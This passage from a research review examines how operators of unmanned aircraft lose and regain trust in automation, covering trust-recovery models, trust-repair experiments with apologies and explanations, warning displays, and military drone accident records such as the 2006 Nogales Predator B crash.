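| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| 4 successes | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 4 more successes | 16 | 5 | 0.76 |
| 4 more successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| A second failure | 20 | 8 | 0.71 |
| 12 more successes | 32 | 8 | 0.80 |

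One failure lowers trust by 0.18, and it takes 12 successes to restore it. If the first event had been a success, trust would have risen by only 0.02. The heavier weight for failures explains part of this difference. Even if failures and successes both had a weight of 1, a failure would lower trust by 0.07, four times as much as a success would raise it, because trust that is already high has more room to fall than to rise. Larger changes after failures in an experiment are therefore not necessarily evidence of a bias against automation.

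The second failure lowers trust by only 0.09, since it is one more event in a longer record. But recovery again takes 12 successes. In this model, the number of successes needed to undo one failure is

(failure weight ÷ success weight) × trust before the failure ÷ (1 − trust before the failure).

The number of successes needed to restore trust after an error depends heavily on how high trust was beforehand, but not on how much experience the operator has. With the same weights, recovery takes 3 successes from a starting trust of 0.50 but 27 from 0.90, so operators may take longest to regain trust in very reliable automation.

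Recovery also depends on how often the automation runs. In the drone experiment, twelve trials took about seven minutes, but a lost-link procedure that runs once a month would take a year to succeed twelve times.

If the automation's reliability stays constant, trust eventually settles at a steady level. With the weights in the example, that level is 0.75 for software that is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.44 for software that is right 70 per cent. To hold trust at 0.80, the software would have to be right about 92 per cent of the time, or 12 successes for each failure. Trust ratings are not estimates of how often the software is right, so these levels alone don't show that the operator's trust is poorly calibrated.

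The model also predicts that each failure in a row will lower trust by less than the one before. From the same starting level, three successive failures lower it by 0.18, 0.12 and 0.08. The later drops would be hard to detect in a small sample, which may have contributed to the plateau in the Beijing experiment.

### How well the model predicts individuals

Guo and Yang tested their model on one participant at a time, using data from the other 38 to estimate the usual values of its four parameters. They then adjusted these values to the participant using ten initial trust ratings and one more rating every ten trials. The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model based on Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo.

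The error fell from 0.085 to 0.059 when participants gave a rating every two trials instead of every 25. Extending the initial period from 5 ratings to 40 reduced the error less, from 0.076 to 0.068.

The comparison somewhat favors the new model, because Optimo normally also uses information about when people intervene, and Guo and Yang restricted all three models to the automation's record of successes and failures. They also did not compare their model with the much simpler rule of assuming that trust has stayed the same since the person's last rating. That rule could predict well once trust has settled, and the new model would have to outperform it to show that counting successes and failures improves predictions much.

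Some people did not follow the expected pattern at all. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types:

- **Bayesian decision makers** adjusted their trust to the software's performance and settled over time.
- **Oscillators** had trust that fluctuated widely.
- **Disbelievers** had low trust throughout. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust.

One of the two measures used to sort people into these groups was how well the model predicted their ratings. People were therefore classed as "Bayesian decision makers" partly because the model fit them, so the groups aren't independent evidence that most people reason this way. The groups do suggest that an average recovery curve could mislead a supervisor about a particular operator, such as a disbeliever, who has little trust to lose and may not gain any from a good record.

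The model also assumes that people learn immediately whether the automation succeeded, but an operator searching for a missing walker may find out only days later that the software missed the person. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* addresses delayed feedback with data from 53 people who did a visual search task over several weeks. Studies of that length resemble an operator's work more closely than a one-hour session with a hundred detections does.

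### Early and late errors

The two mathematical models differ on whether the timing of an error matters in the long run. In the running-count model, final trust depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures. Suppose the operator in the example completes 20 tasks with one failure. Trust falls to 0.62 and recovers to 0.84 if the failure comes first, and rises to 0.93 before dropping to 0.84 if it comes last. Lee and Moray's equation predicts that a late fault will leave lower final trust, because the effect of an early one has had time to fade.

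A search-and-rescue experiment suggests a third possibility, that a bad start does lasting damage to trust. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 28 people, five of them with experience operating unmanned aircraft, used simulated ones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Each person flew four 12-minute missions while software recommended flight paths. The recommendations alternated between good and poor every three minutes, and a poor path might lead through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could update their trust rating, from 1 to 5, at any time by pressing a key, and a prompt reminded them about every 30 seconds.

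Trust in the first three minutes averaged 2.98 when the recommendations were good and 2.66 when they were poor. Poor recommendations at the start also seemed to affect the rest of the mission, as participants then rejected more of the good ones that came later (an average of 2.68, against 2.05 when the mission began with good ones) and accepted fewer of them.

However, the design does not separate the effect of a bad first impression from the effect of time. Good recommendations came in minutes 0 to 3 and 6 to 9 of missions that started well, but in minutes 3 to 6 and 9 to 12 of missions that started badly. In those later minutes, participants may have had more survivors to supply and less time to consider advice. A cleaner test would give everyone the same good recommendations in the final three minutes, after either a good or a poor start.

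Trust can recover after an error, at least in simulated automated driving, where *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) found that malfunctions lowered trust temporarily and error-free driving restored it. In real flights, the timing of an error could also matter, because a failure that operators don't notice cannot lower their trust. In Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment, people were more likely to miss a late failure than an early one.

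### Easy tasks and unnoticed errors

People judge automation more harshly when it fails on an easy task than on a difficult one, according to Madhavan and colleagues (2006), cited by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues. If image software misses a walker standing in an open field, an operator will probably lose more trust than if it misses one under dense trees. The running-count model gives all failures the same weight, but it could easily give failures on easy tasks a larger one. With a weight of 6 instead of 3, such a failure would lower trust in the example from 0.80 to 0.50, and recovery would take 24 successes.

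When software fails at a task that is easy for people, an operator can reasonably expect it to fail at harder ones if the same things are hard for both. But software that detects heat could miss a walker on open, sun-warmed ground and still find one in a shaded wood where a person would see nothing. An operator who assumed from the first miss that the software would also fail in the wood would stop trusting it where it is most useful. Errors are also more obvious on easy tasks, because the operator already knows the right answer, so operators may judge the software more harshly on these tasks partly because they notice more of its errors.

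*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) varies how long people use a decision aid and how conspicuous its errors are, and examines how accurately they estimate its reliability. Whether people notice an error should also matter a great deal for trust.

The next table shows the running-count model's results using the detection rates for a false alarm and a miss from Sibley and colleagues' near-perfect automation experiment. The software is right 90 per cent of the time, the weights are still 1 and 3, and the operator counts every unnoticed error as a success.

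| Share of errors that the operator notices | Level at which trust settles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 |
| 67%, as with the false alarm | 0.82 |
| 34%, as with the miss | 0.90 |

The software's reliability is the same in every row. An operator whose software mostly misses things would trust it more than one whose software mostly raises false alarms, even if neither operator considered one kind of error worse. This fits Jackson and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts when they were equally noticeable. It also means that trust may recover fully either because the automation has stopped failing or because the operator has stopped noticing the failures, so a full recovery is not always a good sign.

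### Teams with an artificial pilot

In surveillance flights, several people may depend on the same automation, so researchers have also studied trust and recovery in three-member photography teams like those Cooke describes. An experimenter poses as an artificial pilot and communicates by text in a restricted, machine-like vocabulary.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that trust in the artificial pilot declined over time in low-, medium- and high-performing teams. Low-performing teams trusted it least. In the juice plant and the drone experiment, by contrast, trust recovered or settled. People may have begun with high expectations of an artificial teammate and lowered them as they learned its limits. The novelty may also have worn off, or the work may have become tiring.

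Teams that distrusted the pilot may have performed worse because they coordinated badly with it, or a poor score may have made them trust it less. Members of low- and medium-performing teams also trusted their human teammates less, which suggests that a poor result can lower trust in everyone involved.

In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues studied how 22 teams recovered their performance after failures during ten 40-minute missions. In an automation failure, a team member's display malfunctioned at a particular target. In an autonomy failure, the artificial pilot gave wrong information or took a wrong action. The teams had a limited time to find a solution. The researchers measured how long each team took to devise a new way of working, how long it took to carry it out, and how quickly the team got a good photograph of each target.

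Teams coped better with the display failures than with the pilot's errors. Demir and colleagues suggest that the display failures were more obvious and that the pilot's odd behaviour took longer to recognise. They also suggest that participants let the pilot's errors continue because they trusted it too much and themselves too little. Similarly, Cooke reports that in related work some participants blamed themselves when the artificial teammate misunderstood them.

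The explanation based on excessive trust is hard to reconcile with the general decline in trust, unless participants trusted the pilot too much in early missions and less in later ones. If so, their responses to its errors should have improved as their trust fell. Comparing trust ratings before each failure with response times would test this directly.

Teammates may also come to differ in how much they trust the automation. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee question the usual assumption that individual and team trust converge over time, because the studies behind it typically last only hours or days. They argue that small events on long missions might cause trust to diverge. Unmanned aircraft crews that rotate shifts over months could face the same problem if one crew has seen a failure that another has only heard about.

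### Using the automation again

An operator who says that trust has recovered may still refuse to use the automation. In Lee's later experiments with the juice plant, operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended on both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. A model combining these two factors with each person's general preference for automatic or manual control explained between 61 and 86 per cent of the variation in use of three automatic controllers. Because operators practise manual control while the automation is out of action, they may become confident enough to keep working by hand even after their trust recovers.

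Muir and Moray (1996) also found a high correlation between trust and use in a process control simulation. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they did not. Ranes and colleagues found no such link among Army aviators, perhaps because the plant operators had much longer to learn about the automation.

Use of automation may also fall faster than it recovers. Raeth and Reising quote the human-factors researcher Victor Riley, who suggested that a pilot who could do a task by hand would quickly switch off failed automation but be slower to turn it back on once it worked again. They say Riley's experiments supported this. Waiting is sensible because a single good result is weak evidence that the automation has been repaired. But an operator supervising several aircraft might not be able to wait, and one who cannot fly the aircraft manually has to keep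 using the automation.

Operators who lose trust in automation may also help it less when it needs them. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play two rounds of a computer game, moving boxes with a virtual robot. For half of them, the robot failed in the second round. The failure made them trust and like the robot less, and made them less dependable partners. The game ended too soon to show whether cooperation recovered. Operators of unmanned aircraft could likewise become less dependable at confirming targets or updating an aircraft's lost-link procedure after a failure.

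### Checking after trust has recovered

Operators generally check automation less as they trust it more. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, and Muir and Moray found the same inverse relationship. In the search-and-rescue experiment, participants were more likely to accept recommendations unread when they had just reported high trust. But trust had a limited effect on how often they checked overall. Participants examined 81 per cent of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding. They rejected 96 sets without reading them and accepted only 23 that way. The analysis also treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent, which makes the link between trust and behaviour look more certain than it is.

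Hartzler and colleagues attribute the frequent checking to low workload. They tried to vary workload by giving participants four aircraft in some missions and eight in others, where the search area was about twice as large. Participants found 91 per cent of survivors with four aircraft and 83 per cent with eight, but their workload ratings hardly differed (51 and 57 out of 100, *p* = 0.057). Neither trust nor responses to recommendations changed with the number of aircraft.

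Measuring trust throughout a mission could help test the Beijing researchers' claim that losing trust adds to workload. This experiment could not test it because participants rated workload only after each mission, and every mission contained the same amount of good and poor advice. Asking for trust ratings also added work, and participants often ignored the on-screen prompts until a researcher told them to respond. An experiment that measured workload every three minutes, such as from eye movements, could show whether workload rose after the advice got worse and whether trust fell before or after workload rose.

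Recovered trust is also a poor signal for when to stop checking. In the earlier example about when to check, checking was worthwhile if the probability of failure was above 1 in 500. Suppose an operator has seen 300 successes and then one failure, and nobody has found the cause. The observed failure rate is 1 in 301, so checking is worthwhile, and the rate would take about 200 more successes to fall to 1 in 500. In the running-count example, trust returned to its old level after 12 successes.

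## Experiments on repairing trust and improving failure detection

Trust can recover as automation continues to work, but designers can also try to restore it deliberately, which is called trust repair. For instance, they can program the automation to apologize or explain itself after an error. However, an apology doesn't make the next error less likely, and an operator who trusts the automation again may check it less, which can make that error harder to catch.

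Suppose software searches 100 images for a missing walker and gets ten wrong, including eight of the 25 images of woodland. The table compares what an operator might do after seeing one such error, assuming that a check always reveals any mistake.

| What the operator hears | What the operator then checks | Images checked | Errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half the images, at random | 50 | 5 |
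| An apology, which restores some trust | Fewer images, at random | 30 | 3 |
| An explanation that the software does badly under trees | Every woodland image | 25 | 8 |

After the apology, the operator makes 20 fewer checks but misses two more errors. The explanation reduces checks even further and helps the operator catch more errors, because the operator knows where to look.

### Apologies in two simulated missions

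In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) had 66 people, most of them students, play a game in which they made their way back to base with little ammunition. A virtual robot advised them about enemies. Its first warning was correct, but it then reported that the way was clear, and an enemy appeared. All participants soon heard a message admitting that the advice had been wrong. For some, the message also included the apology "I am really sorry", an explanation that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, or both.

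Average trust dropped from 5.06 to 4.01 on a seven-point scale after the error, then rose to 4.44 after the message. The rise was significant only among people who heard both the regret and the explanation, though it narrowly missed significance with regret alone (*p* = 0.056). Kox and colleagues conclude that expressing regret was crucial.

The evidence for this is weak. Before the message, the people who were about to hear both parts had, by chance, lost more trust than those about to hear only one, and an unusually low score tends to rise at the next measurement whatever happens in between. The group that heard neither part also finished with higher trust than the group that heard both.

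None of the messages changed how willing people were to follow the robot's next advice, a correct warning to take shelter. Average willingness to follow a warning was 5.85 before the error and 4.43 after it. (The scale is described as having six points, but another reported average is 6.09, so one of those figures must be wrong.) In the reliance-compliance model, a miss should make people doubt an all-clear, not a warning. Here a single miss seems to have made them doubt both, which is a good reason to try to repair trust. But the robot made no second error, so we can't tell from this experiment whether an apology would have led people to accept another false all-clear.

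*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) describes a similar test in which 64 civilians and 65 military personnel watched videos of house searches. A small drone flew ahead and reported whether each floor was safe, but on the second floor it failed to report a thief or a smoking bomb. Half the participants then heard an apology that named the cause, such as a faulty signal from the infrared camera, and the rest heard nothing.

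Civilians regained 0.80 points of trust on a six-point scale with the apology and 0.34 without it, conventionally a medium-sized effect (partial eta squared 0.077). The military participants regained 0.73 points on average, and the apology made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.17). Some of them said afterwards that a colleague might well admit misjudging a situation but would rarely say sorry. This explanation is plausible, but Kox and colleagues analysed the two samples separately and did not test whether they differed. A test on a military sample of this size would fail to detect an effect as large as the civilians' about four times in ten.

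In one of the two houses, the drone also stated how certain it was, giving 70 per cent for the false all-clear. Both samples trusted this drone slightly more overall, and the civilians lost less trust in it after the error. Unlike an apology, a stated certainty could also help an operator catch the error. If the figure is accurate, an all-clear at 70 per cent is wrong three times in ten, so the operator has good reason to check. The participants were watching a video and could not check, but Kox and colleagues cite a driving experiment that tested something similar. Drivers who could see how uncertain the automation was spent more time on other tasks, yet took over faster when they had to.

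### Promises, denials and repeated errors

Esterwood and Robert (2022) distinguish four kinds of trust repair in *Having The Right Attitude*. An apology expresses regret, a denial rejects the blame and often shifts it elsewhere, an explanation gives the reason for the error, and a promise states an intention to do better. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes another of their experiments, in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. None of the four repairs fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

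*When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests, as one possible reason, that trust had no time to recover before the next mistake. But trust probably should not have recovered fully, because three mistakes are good evidence that a fourth is coming. A repair that erased their effect would have left people trusting the robot too much.

Esterwood and Robert also worked with the US Army on unmanned ground vehicles. Their project, the Automotive Research Center's *Situation awareness (SA) and Trust Repair in Multi-Agent Human-Automation Teams*, found that a promise could restore trust but repeated promises did not. The project team recommends promises only where errors are likely to be rare and the system can improve. This is sensible because a promise gives the operator useful information only if the automation has changed, for example because engineers have corrected the software. *Oops, I Did It Again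 (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that failed again after a promise lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure.

Denials do badly both at repairing trust and at helping operators find faults. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that a denial can be worse for trust than no repair at all, and *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) reports that denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation. A false denial would also lead the operator to look for the fault in the wrong place.

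Explanations can mislead in the same way. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which an explanation that blamed external factors restored the most trust. A designer who chose explanations for their effect on trust would blame the weather even when the camera was failing, and the operator would keep trusting the camera on clear days.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust violations due to error or choice*, found that explaining an error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness they measured, but explaining a deliberate choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability, not its perceived goodwill or integrity. An aircraft that abandons a search to follow its lost-link procedure and return home has made no error, so an explanation may do less to restore the trust of an operator who wanted it to stay.

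The best overall estimate of how well trust repair works comes from a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, described in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025). The meta-analysis pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared each kind of repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". This small average could include larger effects in some people. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to differences in people's experience, ability and motivation.

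Two repairs that restore trust equally may still affect behaviour differently. TU Dortmund describes an online experiment in which 261 people used a conversational AI system that failed and then attempted a repair. Human-like repairs and technical explanations restored trust to a similar degree, but more people kept using the system after an explanation, which is desirable only if the system is worth using.

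Actions may repair trust better than words. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective way to repair trust when a robot made repeated mistakes. In a search for a missing walker, the nearest equivalent for an unmanned aircraft might be to fly back over an area that it had searched badly. That would help find the walker even if the operator's trust did not improve.

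### Giving up some authority

*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested a promise combined with a change in behaviour as a way to repair trust. Thirty people led two simulated robots in a search-and-rescue mission. One, RescueBot, explored by itself but needed the participant's permission to call on the other, HelperBot. About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot called on HelperBot without asking.

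All participants then received a promise that RescueBot would do better. For half of them, RescueBot also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let them stop it from using HelperBot. Nine of these 15 people used the button.

Average trust kept falling in both groups, by 1.4 points after the promise alone and by 5.9 points when RescueBot also gave up authority. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.15), but with 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or larger. There was no group without a repair, so it's impossible to tell whether either version helped.

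Other problems may have affected the ratings participants gave at the end of the mission. The simulation slowed down as it ran, until each step took about ten times as long as at the start, and participants complained that the robots were slow. One participant said the robots had acted entirely on the participant's own decisions, so this person may never have noticed the breach. Kroon suggests that the button might have kept reminding people of the breach.

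In the group with the button, people who reported a higher task load tended to regain more trust, or lose less (a correlation of 0.56). If higher trust lowers workload, as the Beijing researchers claim, one would expect the opposite, but 15 people are too few to settle the matter.

Reducing the automation's authority could be worthwhile even if trust never recovers. With less authority, RescueBot had to wait for the leader's decision in more situations. This gave the leader a chance to stop a bad decision by RescueBot, but also more decisions to make. Kroon did not test whether participants caught later errors.

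### Warnings about misbehaving robots

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) at Aalborg University tried to help people notice errors rather than to repair trust. Their 21 participants, mainly students, supervised either three or six simulated robots that followed planned routes on a map. Every five seconds a robot veered off its route. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already redirected it. The map always showed the deviation, and in half the sessions an orange warning icon also appeared beside the robot's name in a list.

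| Effect of adding warnings | Three robots | Six robots |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a robot off its route | 1.0 s faster | 2.1 s faster |
| Robots that stopped completely, per session | No significant change | 1.5 fewer |

The warnings helped people catch errors. With warnings, people responded about as fast to six robots as to three, and they reported a lower mental load. The warnings had no reported effect on how capable people thought the robots were. Participants rated the robots as more capable when there were six, but Bahodi and colleagues had kept the total number of errors the same, so each robot in the larger group went wrong half as often.

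This is the clearest benefit of any remedy described so far, but the test conditions were favourable. The icon was always right, and each session lasted only two and a half minutes. An operator who has learned to watch the list may stop watching the map, and would then be slower to notice a deviation that set off no warning. Some participants in Williams's simulated flights behaved this way, waiting for an alert about a problem they could see. Leaving out the icon for one deviation late in the session would show how much a failed warning harms detection.

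Telling people about a system's errors may also help them trust it appropriately. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* that such communication is important whatever its timing.

### Showing the automation's reasoning

Automation is transparent if its users can understand what it is doing and why. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) summarise a review by Bhaskara and colleagues that distinguishes three levels of transparency. Low transparency gives basic information, such as the automation's plan. Medium transparency adds the reasoning behind its advice, and high transparency adds an estimate of its confidence. Mercado and colleagues (2016) provided examples of all three.

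According to Patton and colleagues, two reviews and a meta-analysis found that people and automation usually performed better together when the automation's reasoning was shown, especially when the person was responding to a suggested decision. Showing only the plan generally did not improve performance. Transparency also helped people match their trust to the automation's reliability. But some experiments found that transparency did not improve performance, and at least one found that it made performance worse.

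Operators can perform better overall while rejecting less bad advice. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them good. When the software gives no reasons for its recommendations, an operator accepts 68 of the good ones and rejects 10 of the bad ones, for 78 correct decisions. When it gives reasons, the operator accepts 76 of the good ones but rejects only 8 of the bad ones, for 84 correct decisions. The reasons persuaded the operator to accept more advice of both kinds, which improved overall performance but let more errors through. Researchers therefore need to report responses to good and bad advice separately.

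An explanation for a recommendation helps an operator reject bad advice if it reveals the mistake. For example, software might recommend a low route and display the reason, which is that its map shows no obstacles. An operator who knows about a new radio mast can see at once that the map is out of date. If the software displays only the length of the route, the operator can't tell that the map omits the mast.

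Patton and colleagues tested the effect of giving reasons for an aid's choices in a task with many steps. In an online experiment, 126 people each steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. They had to work out from the other ships' responses to each move which one was hostile and whether it was hunting or shadowing them. Unaided people had managed this only about half the time in earlier experiments. In this one, an imperfect aid highlighted the most likely suspect, and half the participants also saw a written reason for its choice.

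The aid made people faster and more accurate, though less accurate than they could have been. The written reason had little effect on any aspect of performance. Patton and colleagues had pointed out that people may not attend to an explanation, especially a printed one, because reading it competes with examining the raw data and learning the task. In their experiment, the advice appeared after every move, while participants were also trying to remember how six ships had been moving.

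For an operator of several unmanned aircraft, too, reading a written explanation may be well worth the time when only one decision is pending, but it lengthens the queue when four aircraft are waiting. A mark on the map showing the doubtful part of a route would probably be quicker to understand, and it would direct the operator's attention to the raw data.

### Handing the task back to the operator

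Some remedies for complacency don't involve a message from the automation. Zhang and colleagues summarise an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in which people did tracking and fuel management tasks by hand in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engines. The automation ran throughout for some participants, while others monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. When the automation came back, those who had done the monitoring themselves identified significantly more of its errors than those who had not.

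The result fits the attention model, since ten minutes of manual monitoring would break the habit of ignoring the gauges. But the participants may have become better at recognising a fault, or taken the change as a hint that the gauges mattered. Eye tracking could help separate these explanations. People should look at the gauges more often after the manual period if the benefit came from breaking the habit, but if it came from practice, they might look no more often and still recognise more of the faults they saw.

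Manual periods are easier to arrange for some tasks than for others. Operators of large unmanned aircraft often cannot steer by hand, but they could still monitor the engine themselves for ten minutes, with the software running in the background and sounding an alarm only if they missed a fault. The extra work would be welcome on a quiet flight but could be dangerous when several aircraft needed decisions.

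This remedy is meant to improve checking, and there is no reason to expect it to raise trust. It might even make people less willing to use the automation, because the practice could make them more confident in their own manual control.

### Training with failures

Instructors can also prepare operators before they grow complacent. Bahner and colleagues (2008) studied training that exposes people to automation failures, which could give operators early evidence that checking is worthwhile.

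The running-count model of trust gives a rough idea of how long the lesson might last. With the weights used earlier, an operator who sees 20 successes in training begins work with a trust of 0.93, while one who sees 18 successes and two failures begins at 0.76. After another 100 successes, their trust is 0.98 and 0.94 respectively. The difference has shrunk from about 0.17 to 0.04, which suggests that operators would need refresher training with new failures. However, the model predicts trust, not whether operators check the automation, and a failure that someone has personally caught or missed may be more memorable than its weight implies.

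Seeing automation fail can also make people less willing to work with it. Bahodi and colleagues cite an experiment in which 81.3 per cent of people were willing to help a robot they had seen make no errors, compared with 59.4 per cent of those who had seen it make two major ones. An operator who has watched many staged failures may similarly give up on automation that works well most of the time. Training should reduce this risk if it shows when the automation fails, as well as that it fails. Kox and colleagues, in their paper on house searches, cite a study in which warning people that a task was difficult for a robot softened their reaction when it later made a mistake.

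### Trained operators and students

Of the trust repair and warning experiments whose participants are described here, only the house search included a group of professionals. They were military personnel, not necessarily drone operators, who watched a video and controlled nothing. The first mission game and the Aalborg experiment relied mainly on students, Kroon recruited acquaintances, and Patton and colleagues recruited members of the public online. It is therefore uncertain whether experienced crews would benefit from warnings or written reasons as much as beginners do, or ignore them as often.

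Trust repair could matter less for professional operators, whose procedures may dictate what they check. The Army operators in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had orders to verify every alert, so an apology could hardly have changed what they checked. Where procedures leave the decision to the operator, as they often do for a quick glance at the engine readings, a change in trust could affect safety more. An experiment with operators who have this discretion could follow one error with an apology, a specific explanation or silence, and then introduce a second error of the same kind. Researchers could use trust ratings to test whether the repair had worked, and the operators' responses to the second error to test whether it had made them safer.

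## Accidents, field records and operators' own accounts

Failures in service are unplanned and can crash an aircraft, whereas in an experiment researchers decide what fails and when. Investigators have reconstructed some in-service failures in detail, and researchers have interviewed working operators about others that ended safely.

### What an accident report can show

Investigators can often use recorded data to establish the order of events to the second. They can also inspect the control station to find out what the displays showed and which controls the operator moved. But they cannot determine how much the operator trusted the automation beforehand, and the outcome may affect what an operator remembers after a crash.

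Accident files also leave out the flights on which the same lapse did no harm, so they cannot show on their own whether the lapse made a crash more likely. Suppose investigators study ten crashes from 10,000 flights and find that the crew had skipped a checklist in six of them. If crews skip the checklist on 60 per cent of all flights, a crash is no more likely when they skip it. If they skip it on only 5 per cent, a crash is nearly 30 times as likely when they do.

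Reports of minor incidents could fill part of this gap. *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, an exploratory NASA study, cites an estimate that many minor incidents with the same causes typically precede an accident. It also notes a lack of incident data on the human factors of unmanned aircraft.

### What the mishap reviews counted

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) reviewed US military records for the FAA. An accident could have more than one cause, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

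| Aircraft | Accidents | Involving human factors | Involving failure of the aircraft | Most common human-factors issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) | Landing error (7) |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | 10 (42%) | Four issues, with 2 accidents each |
| Pioneer (Navy) | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) | Landing error (46) |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) | Procedural error (6) |

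The Shadow's automatic landing system failed in another six accidents, which Williams counted separately.

On every type except the Predator, equipment failures were at least as common as human errors. The human-factors column is also weaker evidence about supervision than it seems, because 53 of its 96 accidents were landing errors on the Hunter and Pioneer, which pilots land by steering manually rather than by monitoring automation. The pilot stands beside the runway and lands the aircraft by eye with a hand-held controller, and left and right are reversed when the aircraft flies towards the pilot.

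The Predator's high percentage cannot be compared with the others, because the Air Force released only its most serious mishaps. Many of the Army and Navy records were a sentence long, and Williams relied partly on personal judgement to classify them. The review had no category for complacency or excessive trust, so it cannot show how often either contributed.

Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, reviewed all 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents that the Air Force had on file for fiscal years 1997 to 2005. They looked for causes that tended to occur together in the 48 that involved the crew. Two of the patterns they found, covering 57 per cent of the crew-related mishaps, were consistent with poor situation awareness. This is an inference from investigators' classifications, since nobody had measured what the crews knew at the time. Tvaryanas and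 Thompson traced most of the mishaps to underlying problems in the organisation and the technology.

According to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, mishap rates for the Shadow and the larger Gray Eagle rose in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. As in earlier figures, equipment failures caused most mishaps, but those related to human error had increased significantly.

### Automation that worked as designed

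In laboratory studies, automation usually fails by stopping or giving a wrong answer. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, describes accidents in which the automation worked as designed but still wrecked the aircraft.

In November 2000 a Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, and its altimeter read two feet. When the crew commanded a landing, the helicopter descended two feet, and the software registered a touchdown and shut down the engine.

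A Global Hawk, a large Air Force surveillance aircraft, ran off a runway because its planning software had set a taxi speed of 155 knots. The software assigned that speed between any two points on the route that differed enough in height, a rule that suited descents. After an unplanned landing, two points on the taxi route differed by that much. The crew commanded the aircraft to taxi without knowing the planned speed, and it accelerated until it was moving too fast to make a turn.

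In Skraaning and Jamieson's terms, these are closer to systemic failures than elementary ones. Checking more often would have helped the Global Hawk crew only if they had known where to find the taxi speed and thought to question it. Williams recommends showing operators what the aircraft is about to do, so they can catch an error before the aircraft acts on it.

Other accidents followed a change of control. In one, a maintenance worker switched off a Hunter's autopilot and forgot to turn it back on. The pilot beside the runway took off by hand, which did not require the autopilot, then handed the aircraft to a pilot in the control station. The second pilot expected the autopilot to hold altitude and noticed the descent too late. This resembles complacency more than most of the recorded accidents do, but the crew had no display of the autopilot's status. There is also no record of how often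 the second pilot looked at the altitude, so it is unclear whether the pilot checked it too rarely.

Switching the automation off can also go wrong. Australian Aviation's *Drone pilots warned to expect the 'unexpected' with UAVs* (2022) describes a pilot who flicked a switch to taxi an aircraft by hand after an automatic flight in June 2020. The switch had not fully disengaged the automatic mode, so the aircraft did not respond to the pilot's commands. Predator pilots had to go through four menus to switch off the autopilot, which took about seven seconds, according to an analysis by Tvaryanas that Williams summarises. In laboratory studies, participants who return to manual control can usually start the task without first having to disengage the automation.

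In accident reports, workload is only what investigators judged it to be afterwards. Helios, an experimental high-altitude aircraft, broke up in turbulence in 2003. Investigators wrote that about ten minutes before the breakup the pilot was "progressively becoming task-saturated", partly because of a planned handover. They had a record of the pilot's tasks, but no workload rating comparable with those from experiments. The pilot's panel had no direct control over the aircraft's attitude, so a less busy pilot might not have saved it.

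### The camera lever at Nogales

On 25 April 2006 a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from one while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each console had a lever whose middle position cut off fuel to the engine if the console was controlling the aircraft, but locked the lens opening if it was controlling the camera. Crews usually left the camera console's lever in that position.

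Soon after the pilot took over at 3 a.m., the screen on the flying console went blank and then came back with frozen data. The pilot moved to the camera console and transferred control there, without following the checklist, which called for matching the levers first. Recorded data give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
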